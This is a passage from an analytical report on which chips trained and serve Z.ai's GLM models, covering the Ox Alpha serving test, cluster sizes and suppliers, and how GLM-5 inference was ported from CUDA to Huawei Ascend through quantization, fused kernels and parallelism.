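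Z.ai would have reason to make such a claim in its own publications, since it would help sell both the model and the company's shares. The company's GitHub page for the three models, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, covers benchmarks, downloads and software for running and fine-tuning them, but contains nothing about training chips. It identifies slime as the GLM team's reinforcement learning framework, so the doubts about MindSpore also apply to the later models. The launch post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), opens with the model's long-context abilities, its scores and the changes to its attention, again without mentioning its training chips.

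According to the launch post, Z.ai let every four layers share one indexer to reduce the compute needed for a million-token context. It introduced this change during mid-training, when the model reads sequences of 128,000 tokens. This suggests that Z.ai may not have pre-trained GLM-5.2 from scratch, but started from an earlier state of GLM-5, which has the same size. That would complicate any claim about which chips "trained GLM-5.2", because part of the training would have been done for GLM-5.

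If so, the new training was a small part of the total. GLM-5's training stages with context lengths of 128,000 tokens or more used 550 billion of its 28.5 trillion training tokens, about 2%. Extending GLM-5.2's context to a million tokens must have taken more than that, but most of its training would still have come from GLM-5's original run. A claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 "entirely" on Ascend would then be true only if GLM-5's pre-training also ran on Ascend. Z.ai could settle this by publishing the starting point of the GLM-5.2 run.

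The claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 without Nvidia chips may be true, but for now the only support for it is that news outlets have repeated it. Huawei says that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips handled post-training of DeepSeek's V4, according to Tom's Hardware, so Z.ai plausibly used Ascend chips for some of GLM-5.2's later training. That falls far short of showing that Z.ai used no Nvidia chips at any stage.

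This also weakens the guess by Tom's Hardware that Huawei supplied the gigawatt site's chips, because that guess relied on Z.ai's training history.

### GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, as the AI newsletter Interconnects notes in its article *GLM-5.3*. Only the extra post-training could therefore have moved to new hardware, and Z.ai does not appear to have said where it ran that stage.

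Z.ai was adding Chinese chips for serving at the time, and generating rollouts is much the same work as serving, so it would have made sense to use some of them for post-training. This is speculation, though, and the training engine, which adjusts the weights, could have stayed on other chips.

Z.ai couldn't have made GLM-5.3-Flash by adding post-training to GLM-5.2, because the newer model's design is different enough to need its own pre-training. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes 34 layers that use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text, and 11 that use the older type with an indexer. The model also has a built-in vision encoder, which converts images into a form the network can process. In the launch text, which the Chinese site DoNews included in its report on *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai describes a new multimodal corpus of 30 trillion tokens.

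The claim that GLM-5.3-Flash ran on Chinese chips is solid, but it only covers serving. Before the official release, Z.ai tested the model anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports the company's statement that Chinese chips handled all requests during the test. Z.ai's post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, shortens this to "running entirely on Chinese AI chips", which could be misread as a claim about training, as the Reuters sentence about GLM-5 was. The launch text describes the chips that served the model in some detail but doesn't mention the chips that trained it.

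TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes GLM-5.4 as a coding model that can now also process images. There is no known statement about the hardware used to train GLM-5.4 or GLM-5.3-FlashX. GLM-5.4 is less than two weeks old, so a later technical report could still cover its training hardware.

### Could any of these runs have used the gigawatt site?

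Four of the models came out before Bloomberg reported on July 20 that the site was finished and partly running: GLM-Image and GLM-5 more than five months before, GLM-5.1 more than three months before, and GLM-5.2 about five weeks before. The first hall's start date is unknown, so it could conceivably have been running for a short time at the end of GLM-5.2's training. But a data center that opened in July can't have produced any of these four models, so if Z.ai trained them on Chinese chips, as has been claimed, it must have used other clusters.

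GLM-5.3 appeared 25 days after the Bloomberg article. Its final post-training could have overlapped with the site's first weeks of operation. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a rough calculation shows how tight the timing would have been. With 18 billion active parameters and one pass over the corpus, pre-training takes about

6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

At 30% of peak, 10,000 Ascend 910C chips would need about 16 days for pre-training. The public test of Ox Alpha began around August 19, a month after the Bloomberg article. That would have left two weeks for post-training and preparation, with no time to fix the faults that usually occur in a new cluster. A larger cluster, or a hall that had opened in the spring, would make the schedule easier to meet. More likely, pre-training was finished or nearly finished when the site opened.

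GLM-5.4 is the first flagship model that Z.ai would have had ample time to train on the new cluster. It was released four months after the Bloomberg article, and its new image handling and repeated layers probably required substantial training. Z.ai would have even more reason to use such a large cluster for GLM-5.5, which is much larger. However, timing alone can show only that Z.ai could have trained a model there.

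The reports describe the site's purpose only in general terms. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), for example, describes it as the "training and development" of frontier models. No public source is known to link any GLM training run, finished or in progress, to the data center.

### The Nvidia chips Z.ai may still use

Z.ai does not appear to have published how many Nvidia chips it owns or rents, or whether it still uses any, so the available evidence is indirect. Its board secretary said in August that the company combines its own clusters with leased capacity and purchased services, but did not break these down by chip brand.

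The GLM-5 report describes CUDA experiments and FP8 rollouts. If these ran on Nvidia hardware, Z.ai had access to a considerable amount of it until around the end of 2025, almost a year after the Entity List decision. One rollout setup alone used 64 accelerators. The report also mentions more than 1,000 rollouts running at once, although one accelerator can handle several. This doesn't show whether Z.ai owned the chips. For GLM-130B, for instance, researchers had access to 768 A100s for only about two months.

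In the launch text for GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai writes that it first tried serving large-scale traffic from a big cluster of Chinese chips in the week before August 26. Millions of developers were already using its models by then, so their earlier requests must have gone mostly to smaller Chinese clusters or to other chips, most likely Nvidia's. Z.ai also compares the new cluster's cost per token with that of mainstream Nvidia GPUs, which suggests that its engineers had Nvidia GPUs to test, though they could have used published figures.

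The GLM-5.2 launch post includes scores on PostTrainBench, a test in which each AI agent gets an Nvidia H100 and has to improve a small model with it. Somebody, possibly the benchmark's creators or a cloud provider, therefore ran GLM-5.2's agent with an H100 in or before June 2026. The test needs so few chips that it isn't evidence about Z.ai's main chip supply.

TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reports that Z.ai added more than 50,000 Chinese chips by August 12, and that its registered API users grew by about two million in little over a month. With demand growing that fast, Z.ai had good reason to keep its older Nvidia chips running too. In late 2026 it most likely uses a mix of both, with the Chinese share growing quickly, but the proportions are unknown.

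### The evidence for each model

In the table, "strong" means a specific statement by Z.ai that nothing contradicts. No outside measurement supports any of the training claims.

| Model | Claim about Chinese chips | Source of the claim | Strength as evidence about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | Z.ai trained it on Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore | Z.ai's announcement, reported by Invezz and eWeek | Strong, but the number of chips is undisclosed and the older base model is not covered |
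| GLM-5 | Z.ai trained it on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips with MindSpore | Blogs from February 2026; Tom's Hardware credits Z.ai without citing a document | Weak; details in *GLM-5* point to Nvidia chips for some reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5.1 | None of its own; included in claims about the "GLM-5 family" | Tom's Hardware | Weak; depends on GLM-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai trained it only on Ascend chips | Hong credits Z.ai; Tom's Hardware writes "purportedly" | Weak; no known Z.ai document supports it |
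| GLM-5.3 | No separate claim known; same base model as GLM-5.2 | – | None for the new post-training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Chinese chips served all requests in the Ox Alpha test | Z.ai, in *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, and its launch text | None; the claim is about serving |
| GLM-5.3-FlashX | No training claim known | – | None |
| GLM-5.4 | No training claim known | – | None; its timing would allow use of the gigawatt site |

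## Which GLM services run on Chinese chips?

GLM-5.3-Flash appears to be the only GLM model that Z.ai claims to serve entirely on Chinese chips. The company first made this claim in August 2026 about an anonymous public test of the model, under the name Ox Alpha, and extended it to the released model a day later. Z.ai makes a weaker claim about its services as a whole. The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* describes Chinese chips as "a primary inference compute resource", which does not rule out other chips.

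| Service | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ox Alpha test, August 20–26 | All Chinese | Z.ai's launch text |
| GLM-5.3-Flash on Z.ai's own platforms | All Chinese at launch; no later confirmation known | Z.ai's statement of August 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash from other hosts | Depends on the host; some use Nvidia | The hosts' own statements |
| API for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Probably a mix; shares unknown | Indirect evidence |
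| GLM-5.1-highspeed | Unknown | – |
| GLM Coding Plan | Depends on the model the subscriber chooses | – |
| GLM-5.3-FlashX and GLM-5.4 | Unknown | – |

### The Ox Alpha test

Ox Alpha went online on August 20, according to All About Industries' *Zhipu is running a new AI model* (2026). Developers could use it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, and OpenCode, a coding tool. The OpenRouter version was free and had no named developer, but users soon guessed that it came from Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Z.ai had also tested GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter earlier in the year, as "Pony Alpha", according to *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* by the Chinese business outlet LatePost.

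Z.ai identified itself on August 26. In its launch text, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the company said it ran the test to gather feedback. According to Z.ai, Ox Alpha was that week's most popular model, and Chinese chips handled all of its traffic. According to the interim results, the model topped OpenRouter's ranking on its first day and set a record there for tokens used in a day. Within a week it was the most used model on both platforms.

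OpenRouter and OpenCode can count the tokens that pass through them, so they could contradict Z.ai if it exaggerated the traffic. They can't see which chips produced the answers, so the hardware claim depends on Z.ai's word, but there is some reason to trust it. Five days after the launch, Z.ai told investors in a results announcement that this was the first time it had "fully deployed a domestic chip cluster" for traffic on this scale. A listed company can face penalties for misleading investors in such an announcement, which makes this better evidence than a product page.

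晚点LatePost points out that the free access helps explain the records. Free access also makes the test a poor guide to what people would pay for. The test is more useful for judging the chips, because a free request takes as much computing as a paid one.

### How much traffic did it handle?

Z.ai puts the total at more than 62 trillion tokens over six days, which gives

62 trillion ÷ 6 ≈ 10 trillion tokens a day.

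Press reports are consistent with this rate. LatePost heard that the model had passed 50 trillion tokens in five days. The financial outlet Caixin reported more than 60 trillion for the period before the release, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an item on the state-run portal China.org.cn.

According to 龙's *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验*, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that 100 trillion tokens a day of free traffic had run on Chinese chips. The article repeats this figure in its summary, but its first paragraphs give a total of 50 trillion for five days, a tenth as much per day. KOCPC's *Ox Alpha’s true identity revealed* (2026) attributes a figure of 100 trillion tokens to Z.ai itself.

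The higher rate is almost certainly wrong, and a misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy. At that rate, the total would have reached 600 trillion tokens in six days, a number Z.ai had every reason to give investors if it were true. The rate would also have been far above that of all the models on OpenRouter combined, which handled 46.7 trillion tokens in the week from June 29 to July 5, or less than 7 trillion a day, according to a Daily Economic News calculation carried by 证券时报's *智谱GLM：AI在十万卡国产集群上自建推理系统 两周推理吞吐大幅提升*.

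Z.ai's claim that Ox Alpha increased overall platform traffic by more than 20% is harder to interpret. If all 10 trillion tokens a day had been new traffic and the increase was close to 20%, the platforms would have been handling about 50 trillion a day beforehand, far above OpenRouter's level in July. Much of Ox Alpha's traffic probably came from people switching from other models. DeepSeek had recently raised the price of its V4 Flash model, and use of that model on OpenCode had halved, according to LatePost, so many developers were looking for a cheap replacement.

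### How many chips did it use?

Z.ai has published two different chip counts. The launch text describes a serving system that works across "tens of thousands of domestically developed accelerators". The interim results, released five days later, describe "a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips".

LatePost had already reported the larger number early on August 27, saying that Z.ai was using more than 100,000 Chinese chips to serve the model. 龙 attributes that number to Z.ai's technical document, but the English launch text doesn't contain it. Later that morning, the financial outlet Yicai reported that Z.ai had officially confirmed serving all of the released model's online traffic on 100,000 Chinese chips (吕, 2026, *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量*). In September the GLM team again described a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, according to 证券时报.

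Both chip counts could be accurate. The interim results give the larger one in a passage about Z.ai's serving in general, not GLM-5.3-Flash alone, so the cluster may have had more than 100,000 chips, with tens of thousands running Ox Alpha at any one time. "Tens of thousands" could also be loose wording. Either way, 100,000 is the better-supported size for the cluster, and how much of it the test needed is less clear.

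The traffic doesn't settle this. Spread over 100,000 chips, 62 trillion tokens in six days comes to

62 × 10¹² ÷ (518,400 seconds × 100,000 chips) ≈ 1,200 tokens per second per chip.

At two operations per active parameter, that is about 43 trillion operations a second, or roughly 3% of the 8-bit peak that Alderson estimates for an Ascend 910C. The figure would be lower if many prompts repeated text already in the KV cache. Half as many chips could easily have done this arithmetic. But the cluster may not have been mostly idle, because memory limits answer generation more than arithmetic does, and a service needs spare chips for busy hours.

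### Who made and supplied the chips?

Z.ai has not named the chipmakers. LatePost reported that the chips may come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and that Z.ai didn't comment. STAR Market Daily named the same three companies a few hours later, in a report relayed by 钛媒体's *10万张国产卡支持海外最火模型“牛来*. Both outlets use the same word for "may", so the second report could be repeating the first.

The list is plausible, since the GLM-5 team has adapted its model to chips from all three makers. Moore Threads announced in June that it had adapted GLM-5.2 to its MTT S5000 accelerator on the day of the model's release, 证券时报 reports. The company said this built on its earlier work with GLM-5.1, in which prefill and decode ran on different kinds of chips. An operator could use that method to combine several makers' chips in one service, running each phase on the chips that suit it. But chipmakers often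 announce that a new model works on their hardware, and such announcements don't show that Z.ai bought the chips.

The evidence is firmer for one supplier, the Chinese AI company SenseTime. On August 27, it told 证券时报 that its data center business was providing Chinese computing power and "token services" for GLM-5.3-Flash. This could mean that SenseTime rents chips to Z.ai, sells access to the model on its own platform, or both. If it rents chips to Z.ai, some of the 100,000 chips may be in SenseTime's data centers.

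SenseTime probably couldn't have handled all of the test's traffic. It averaged 2.42 trillion tokens a day across all models in July, about a quarter of Ox Alpha's daily average, and expected to pass 10 trillion only by the end of the year.

### GLM-5.3-Flash since its release

Z.ai told Yicai on August 27 that Chinese chips served all online traffic for the released model, GLM-5.3-Flash. That should include the API, the coding subscription and the chat website, which all offered the model from the start. In September, the GLM team said the system was in production use but repeated the traffic figure from the August test. Z.ai is not known to have said that every request still goes to Chinese chips, though it has no obvious reason to move a service it built for them.

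The claim doesn't extend to other companies that host the model. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT License, so anyone can run the model on any suitable hardware. GMI Cloud, for example, serves it on Nvidia GPUs, according to the company's article, also titled *GLM-5.3-Flash*. A developer who uses GLM-5.3-Flash through an overseas host may therefore be using no Chinese chips.

By contrast, developers outside China who used Ox Alpha were relying on Chinese chips. STAR Market Daily called the test the first time Chinese AI chips had served real demand abroad on a large scale. Z.ai has not said where those chips are, but they are probably in China.

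### The API for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai hasn't disclosed which chips run its larger models for paying customers. The Ox Alpha test was its first full deployment of a Chinese cluster for very heavy traffic. GLM-5.2 had already been on sale for two months by then, so other chips probably handled some of its early requests.

Chinese chips probably served some GLM-5.2 requests, since Z.ai describes them as a main resource for inference and says it has been adding them since the beginning of 2026. Their share of those requests could be anywhere from a small fraction to a large majority.

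GLM-5.3 came out on August 14, but Z.ai didn't open its own API until August 19, according to 证券时报. The Chinese cloud provider JD Cloud offered the model from the first day. Z.ai may have needed the five days to find enough chips, but it could also have delayed the API for testing or commercial reasons. The Ox Alpha test began a day after the API opened, so Z.ai had to run both services at once. Ox Alpha, the smaller model, had new chips and its own inference engine, so the two services plausibly ran on separate hardware.

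### The coding subscription and the high-speed service

The GLM Coding Plan is a subscription that gives programmers a quota of requests for their coding tools. It covers more than one model, so one subscriber's requests can run on different hardware. Requests to GLM-5.3-Flash ran on Chinese chips, at least at launch, but the hardware that serves GLM-5.3 is unknown.

The plan gives subscribers three times as much use of GLM-5.3-Flash as of GLM-5.3, which probably moves some demand onto Chinese chips. Z.ai may not have intended this shift, since the smaller model is much cheaper to run and that alone would explain the larger quota.

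GLM-5.1-highspeed, a faster version of the GLM-5.1 API, reached 400 tokens per second on May 22, compared with 50 to 60 before, according to SuanNi's *How GLM‑5.1‑highspeed Achieves 7× Faster Inference*. SuanNi also reports that a seven-minute job now takes 30 seconds. That is a 14-fold speedup, about twice what the token speeds imply, so something besides faster generation may have shortened the job.

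The speed doesn't reveal which chips the service uses. With 8-bit weights, generating 400 tokens per second one at a time for a single user requires reading

400 × 40 GB = 16 TB per second.

Alderson estimates that sixteen Ascend 910C chips have a combined memory bandwidth of about 48 terabytes per second; sixteen Nvidia H100s have about 54. Either group has enough in theory, and drafting several tokens at a time would lower the requirement. The harder problem is passing results between chips quickly enough, which depends on the network and software as much as on the chip. Z.ai does not appear to have said which hardware it uses.

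### Shortages and rationing

Z.ai was short of serving capacity in the summer of 2026. It restricted sales of the Coding Plan and reopened them on July 31 at a higher price, according to TechNode, which cites LatePost. The interim results list four versions of the plan (Lite, Pro, Max and Team) and give August as the month it opened to all users. The dates may differ because Z.ai lifted the restrictions in stages.

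By the end of August, customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens on Z.ai's platform as at the start of the year, and Coding Plan use had grown more than 23-fold. The average API price roughly doubled over the same period. Z.ai still encourages subscribers to avoid busy hours by letting requests at off-peak times and on weekends use half as much of their quota.

The new Chinese chips seem to have eased the shortage. TechNode reported on August 12 that Z.ai had switched on more than 50,000 of them to meet demand for inference. About a week later, Z.ai could give away 10 trillion tokens a day, though it had recently been limiting sales to paying customers. The price increase may also have freed some capacity, but a free service of that size would have been hard to run without a lot of new hardware.

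Z.ai describes serving on its Chinese cluster as "efficient and reliable", but its launch text includes no uptime, error rate or response times. The company also doesn't appear to have published a record of outages on the cluster. Completing 62 trillion tokens' worth of requests in six days shows that the system could sustain heavy traffic for that long, but not how often requests failed or how the chips hold up over months.

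### Is the serving cluster at the gigawatt site?

No known source places the cluster at the gigawatt site. The launch text and the interim results describe the cluster without giving its location, and the July reports about the site appeared before Z.ai disclosed the cluster.

The timing fits, since the site was partly running by July 20 and Z.ai switched on the 50,000 new chips by August 12. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about 150 of the site's 1,000 megawatts, so the site could power it while partly open.

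SenseTime's involvement suggests that Ox Alpha ran at least partly outside the gigawatt site, because SenseTime has its own data centers. Z.ai also rents computing power from others, and it can call machines in several places a "cluster" if its software schedules them together. Some of the chips that served Ox Alpha may well be at the gigawatt site, but the test is not evidence that the site works.

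## How was the inference software moved from CUDA to Chinese chips?

Most of Nvidia's AI software has a counterpart for Huawei's Ascend chips, and ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication already had Ascend kernels. The newer parts of GLM-5's attention needed new kernels, and the GLM-5 team also had to compress the model and adapt two inference engines. The technical report *GLM-5* describes this work for Ascend but not for other Chinese chips, and it gives no speed measurements. No known source connects any of this work to the gigawatt site.

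### The layers of the stack

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the Ascend software and contrasts it with Nvidia's. The table lists the layers from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming platform | Compiles and runs kernels; supplies finished ones | CUDA | CANN |
| Communication library | Moves and combines data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
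| PyTorch backend | Turns PyTorch operations into kernels for the chip | PyTorch's CUDA backend | torch_npu |
| Graph capture | Records a series of kernels and replays it | CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
| Automatic kernel compiler | Writes new kernels while the model runs | TorchInductor | None for inference |
| Inference engine | Schedules requests and runs the model | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang's Ascend version |

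To multiply two matrices, the engine calls the usual PyTorch function, torch_npu finds the matching CANN kernel, and the chip runs it. If the matrices are spread over several chips, HCCL combines the partial results. An engineer can therefore move much of a model's Python code to Ascend with few changes.

The higher layers of the Ascend software match their CUDA counterparts less closely. vLLM-Ascend is a separate plugin that rewrites or overrides large parts of vLLM, so a new vLLM feature may reach Ascend users late or only in part. Ascend also lacks an equivalent of TorchInductor, the compiler that can generate a kernel on Nvidia chips for an operation that no library covers. On Ascend, the engine has to run such an operation as a series of smaller ones, which is usually much slower.

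### One operation on two kinds of chip

The indexer in GLM-5's sparse attention, for example, picks out the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to each new token in four steps. It scores all the earlier tokens with a matrix multiplication, sets negative scores to zero with a function called ReLU, sums the scores over its parallel heads, and finds the highest totals.

A CUDA kernel for this job divides the work among thousands of threads and is compiled into Nvidia's instructions, which an Ascend chip can't execute. Translating the instructions would not be enough to make the kernel fast, because an Ascend core is organized differently. It has a "cube" unit for matrix multiplication, a "vector" unit for simpler operations such as ReLU, and an engine that moves data between memories. The programmer has to plan the work so that none of these waits long for another.

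The alternative is to chain together four standard CANN operators. This gives the right answer, but each operator writes its results to the chip's main memory and the next one reads them back. Take the last 4,096 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt. At two bytes a score, one head produces

4,096 × 100,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.8 GB

of scores in each layer. Writing and reading them for ReLU and then for the sum moves about 3.3 gigabytes. At the three terabytes a second that Alderson estimates for an Ascend 910C, this takes 1.1 milliseconds, or about 85 milliseconds over 78 layers. All the model's main arithmetic for those 4,096 tokens would take about 200 milliseconds at the chip's theoretical peak. With three or more heads, the chip would spend longer moving scores than running the rest of the model.

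A single kernel that does all four steps can keep small blocks of scores inside the core and write out only the selected positions. Somebody has to write a version of this kernel for each kind of chip. For GLM-5, SGLang's guide recommends kernels from Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM library on the B200, and different ones, written in the TileLang language, on chips from the American company AMD. It also warns that one method of drafting tokens ahead doesn't work for GLM-5 on AMD. So some of the difficulty comes from leaving CUDA, whichever country the new chip comes from.

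### Fitting GLM-5 on one machine

The GLM-5 team wanted to run the model on a single Atlas 800T A3. Huawei's A3 machines appear to software as 16 devices with 64 gigabytes of memory each, according to the deployment guide vLLM's *GLM-5/GLM-5.1*. These are probably eight 910C chips, since each 910C consists of two halves. The total is

16 × 64 GB = 1,024 GB.

Stored as 16-bit numbers, GLM-5's 744 billion parameters take up 1,488 gigabytes, too much for one machine. So the team used a mixed format called W4A8, which stores the experts' weights in 4 bits and most other weights in 8 bits. The activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes, are also 8-bit.

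The experts hold nearly all of the parameters. At the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists for GLM-5.2, which has the same size, the 256 experts in one layer have about 9.66 billion parameters, and 75 layers contain experts. That gives

- **experts:** 75 × 9.66 billion ≈ 725 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes ≈ 362 GB
- **everything else:** 744 − 725 = 19 billion parameters × 1 byte ≈ 19 GB

or roughly 380 gigabytes in all. The true size is a little larger, because the files also contain scaling factors and an extra layer for drafting tokens.

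The technical report presents W4A8 as the way to fit the model on one machine, but the simpler 8-bit format, W8A8, also fits. What W4A8 adds is room for the KV cache. vLLM's example settings show the difference:

| Weights | Approximate size | Hardware | Maximum context in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,488 GB | Two A3 machines | 8,192 tokens |
| W8A8 | 744 GB | One A3 machine | 40,960 tokens |
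| W4A8 | 380 GB | One A3 machine | 200,000 tokens |
| W4A8 | 380 GB | One older A2 machine (8 × 64 GB) | 32,768 tokens |

The one-machine settings for the A3 spread every attention layer over all 16 devices. Each device then probably needs its own copy of the cache, because GLM-5's attention heads share the same compressed values. At 90 kilobytes per token, a context of 200,000 tokens takes 18 gigabytes on every device. These settings let vLLM use 95% of the memory, which leaves about 14 gigabytes per device after loading W8A8 weights and 37 after loading W4A8 weights, so a context of that length fits only with the W4A8 weights.

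Smaller weights also make decode faster, since the chip has less to read. For one user, each token uses about 23 billion expert parameters and 17 billion others, so with W4A8 the chip reads about 29 gigabytes per token instead of 40. When many users share the machine, it reads most of the experts, and the reduction approaches half.

### Limiting the damage from rounding

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The quantization software divides the range of a group of numbers into 16 steps and rounds each number to the nearest step. If one number in the group is 100 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, the steps are so far apart that all the others become zero. Eight bits give 256 steps, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Large language models regularly produce such outliers, especially in their activations.

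The GLM-5 team used Huawei's quantization tool, msModelSlim, with two methods against this. One is QuaRot, which multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix before rounding them. A rotation spreads a large value over many positions. In a simple case with four positions, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which is much easier to round. The software applies the opposite rotation to the weights in advance. For activations x, weights W and a rotation R,

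(xR)(RᵀW) = xW,

so the result would be the same as before if there were no rounding.

The other method, Flex_AWQ_SSZ, uses sample data to choose the scaling factors for the weights. Z.ai's article *GLM-5 x Ascend* (February 13, 2026) adds that activations get a separate scale for each token, and weights get one for each output channel. Engineers can also return sensitive layers, such as the gates that choose the experts, to higher precision.

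The team reports no significant loss of accuracy but gives no scores for the compressed model. The best outside figure comes from FlagOS, an open-source project that builds one software stack for many brands of AI chip. Its W4A8 version of GLM-5 on Ascend scored 82.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 86% in Z.ai's report. The gap is about seven of the test's 198 questions, and may partly be due to chance or to differences in how the two groups ran the test. FlagOS also lists a higher score on the AIME mathematics contest than Z.ai does, but the scores can't be compared because they are for different years' contests.

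### The three fused kernels

A fused kernel combines several smaller kernels into a single launch. The GLM-5 team describes three fused kernels for Ascend chips, all used for sparse attention.

Lightning Indexer combines the four indexer steps described above. This avoids repeated memory accesses, and the chip can fetch the next block of data while it processes the current one. This matters most for long contexts, because the number of scores grows with the number of earlier tokens.

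The Sparse Flash Attention kernel computes attention over the 2,048 tokens that the indexer selects. These tokens are scattered across the KV cache, and a chip reads scattered data more slowly than one continuous block. The kernel hides part of this delay by gathering some tokens while it computes attention over others. Each cached token takes up 576 two-byte values, so the kernel reads only 2.4 megabytes per layer for each new token, whereas full attention over a 100,000-token context would read 115 megabytes.

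MLAPO merges the 13 small operators that prepare the inputs to attention into one. These operators compress the new token's data and adjust it in other ways. Each does so little that launching it can take longer than running it. Merging them removes 12 launches per layer, or more than 900 for one pass through 78 layers. If a launch took five microseconds, which is plausible without graph capture, this would save nearly 5 milliseconds per pass. MLAPO also lets the cube and vector units work at the same time.

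Neither the technical report nor *GLM-5 x Ascend* gives the speedup from any of these kernels. The designs are sensible, and engineers use the same kind of fusion on Nvidia chips, but it is unclear how close the Ascend versions come to the chip's limits.

### Scheduling, caching and splitting the work

Fast kernels help less if the accelerator has to wait for the CPU that directs it. At the end of each decode step, the accelerator sends the chosen token to the CPU, then sits idle while the CPU updates its records and prepares the next step. With asynchronous scheduling, vLLM-Ascend prepares most of the next step while the current one is still running, which almost eliminates the idle time.

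Prefix caching avoids repeated work across requests. A coding agent may send the same 100,000 tokens of code dozens of times, each time with a few new lines at the end. The engine can keep the KV cache from the first request and process only the new lines. On a 910C at its theoretical peak, this saves about five seconds of arithmetic on each later request.

SGLang stores such shared beginnings in a tree, called RadixCache, to find the longest match quickly. vLLM can also move caches from the accelerator's scarce memory to the machine's ordinary memory. The cache for the programmer's 100,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes, and copying it back is usually much faster than recomputing it.

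The team also had to decide how to divide the model among the devices. It chose a hybrid of two methods:

- With data parallelism, each device or small group of devices runs the attention layers for different users. A user's cache then has to exist in only one place. If all 16 devices worked on every user's attention together, eight users with 100,000 tokens each would need 72 gigabytes of cache on every device, more than its entire memory.
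- With expert parallelism, each device holds different experts, which here means 16 of the 256 in each layer.

With data parallelism, each device would normally need a full copy of everything except the experts. That copy would take up 19 of the device's 64 gigabytes of memory, in addition to about 23 for its share of the experts. The team therefore split some of the largest non-expert matrices across several devices, but only devices joined by Huawei's fastest links.

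Splitting matrices across devices creates more communication. Normally, each device computes a partial result for all tokens, and an operation called AllReduce gives every device the full sum. FlashComm splits AllReduce into two steps. After the first, each device has the full sum for only some of the tokens and does the next small calculations on those. The second step then shares the results, so the 16 devices don't all repeat the same calculations. The engine can also run some of the communication at the same time as other work. SGLang can also split a batch of requests in two and compute one half while the other half's data are in transit.

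The last measure is multi-token prediction, which GLM-5 uses to draft tokens ahead. Checking the drafts uses arithmetic units that are mostly idle during decode. A single user gains less than this suggests, because checking five tokens at once can require the chip to read the weights of up to 40 experts per layer instead of eight. With many users, the chip would read most of those weights anyway.

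Public support for these features was uneven. SGLang's guide to GLM-5 on Ascend lists running prefill and decode on separate machines as "not tested yet", though vLLM's guide covers this setup. SGLang's two-machine example also turns RadixCache off. Z.ai may have had better private versions. In *GLM-5 x Ascend*, Z.ai wrote that Chinese clusters handled the surge of users after the model's launch, so at least some of this software was apparently in commercial use in February 2026.

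### Testing the claims about speed and cost

The chapter on Chinese chips ends with the claims that GLM-5 on a single Chinese machine performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and that this cuts the cost of deployment for long sequences by 50%. The technical report doesn't identify the foreign hardware, the length of the sequences or the number of users, and gives no speeds or prices.

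*GLM-5 x Ascend* says the comparison is with "dual H100 setups" and limits the saving to uses that involve long sequences and need fast responses. Z.ai most likely means two servers with eight H100s each, because two H100 chips have only 160 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what GLM-5 needs even in W4A8. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* puts the minimum for 8-bit weights at eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

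The chips' specifications allow a rough check of that comparison. The last column gives the time to read all the weights once, which limits decode when many users share the hardware. The Ascend figures for bandwidth and arithmetic use Alderson's estimates.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit arithmetic | Weight format | Time to read all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Atlas A3 (eight 910C) | 1,024 GB | 24 TB/s | 12.8 PFLOP/s | W4A8 | 16 ms |
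| Two H100 servers | 1,280 GB | 54 TB/s | 31.7 PFLOP/s | 8-bit | 14 ms |
| One H100 server | 640 GB | 27 TB/s | 15.8 PFLOP/s | W4A8 | 14 ms |

So the Atlas machine could come close to two H100 servers in decode, but only because its weights take up half as much space. Engineers can use 4-bit weights on Nvidia chips too, and the model would then fit on one H100 server. That server would be about as fast as the Atlas machine by this measure and would avoid the slower connection between two servers. In prefill, where arithmetic matters most, two H100 servers should be much faster than the Atlas machine.

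With W4A8 weights, the Atlas machine has about 640 gigabytes of memory left for caches and other data, compared with 260 on one H100 server, so it could plausibly handle long sequences better. The 50% figure may come almost entirely from counting one Atlas machine instead of two H100 servers. It would then depend on what each machine costs and on the H100 servers using 8-bit weights, and Z.ai has published neither detail.

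### What broke in an independent test

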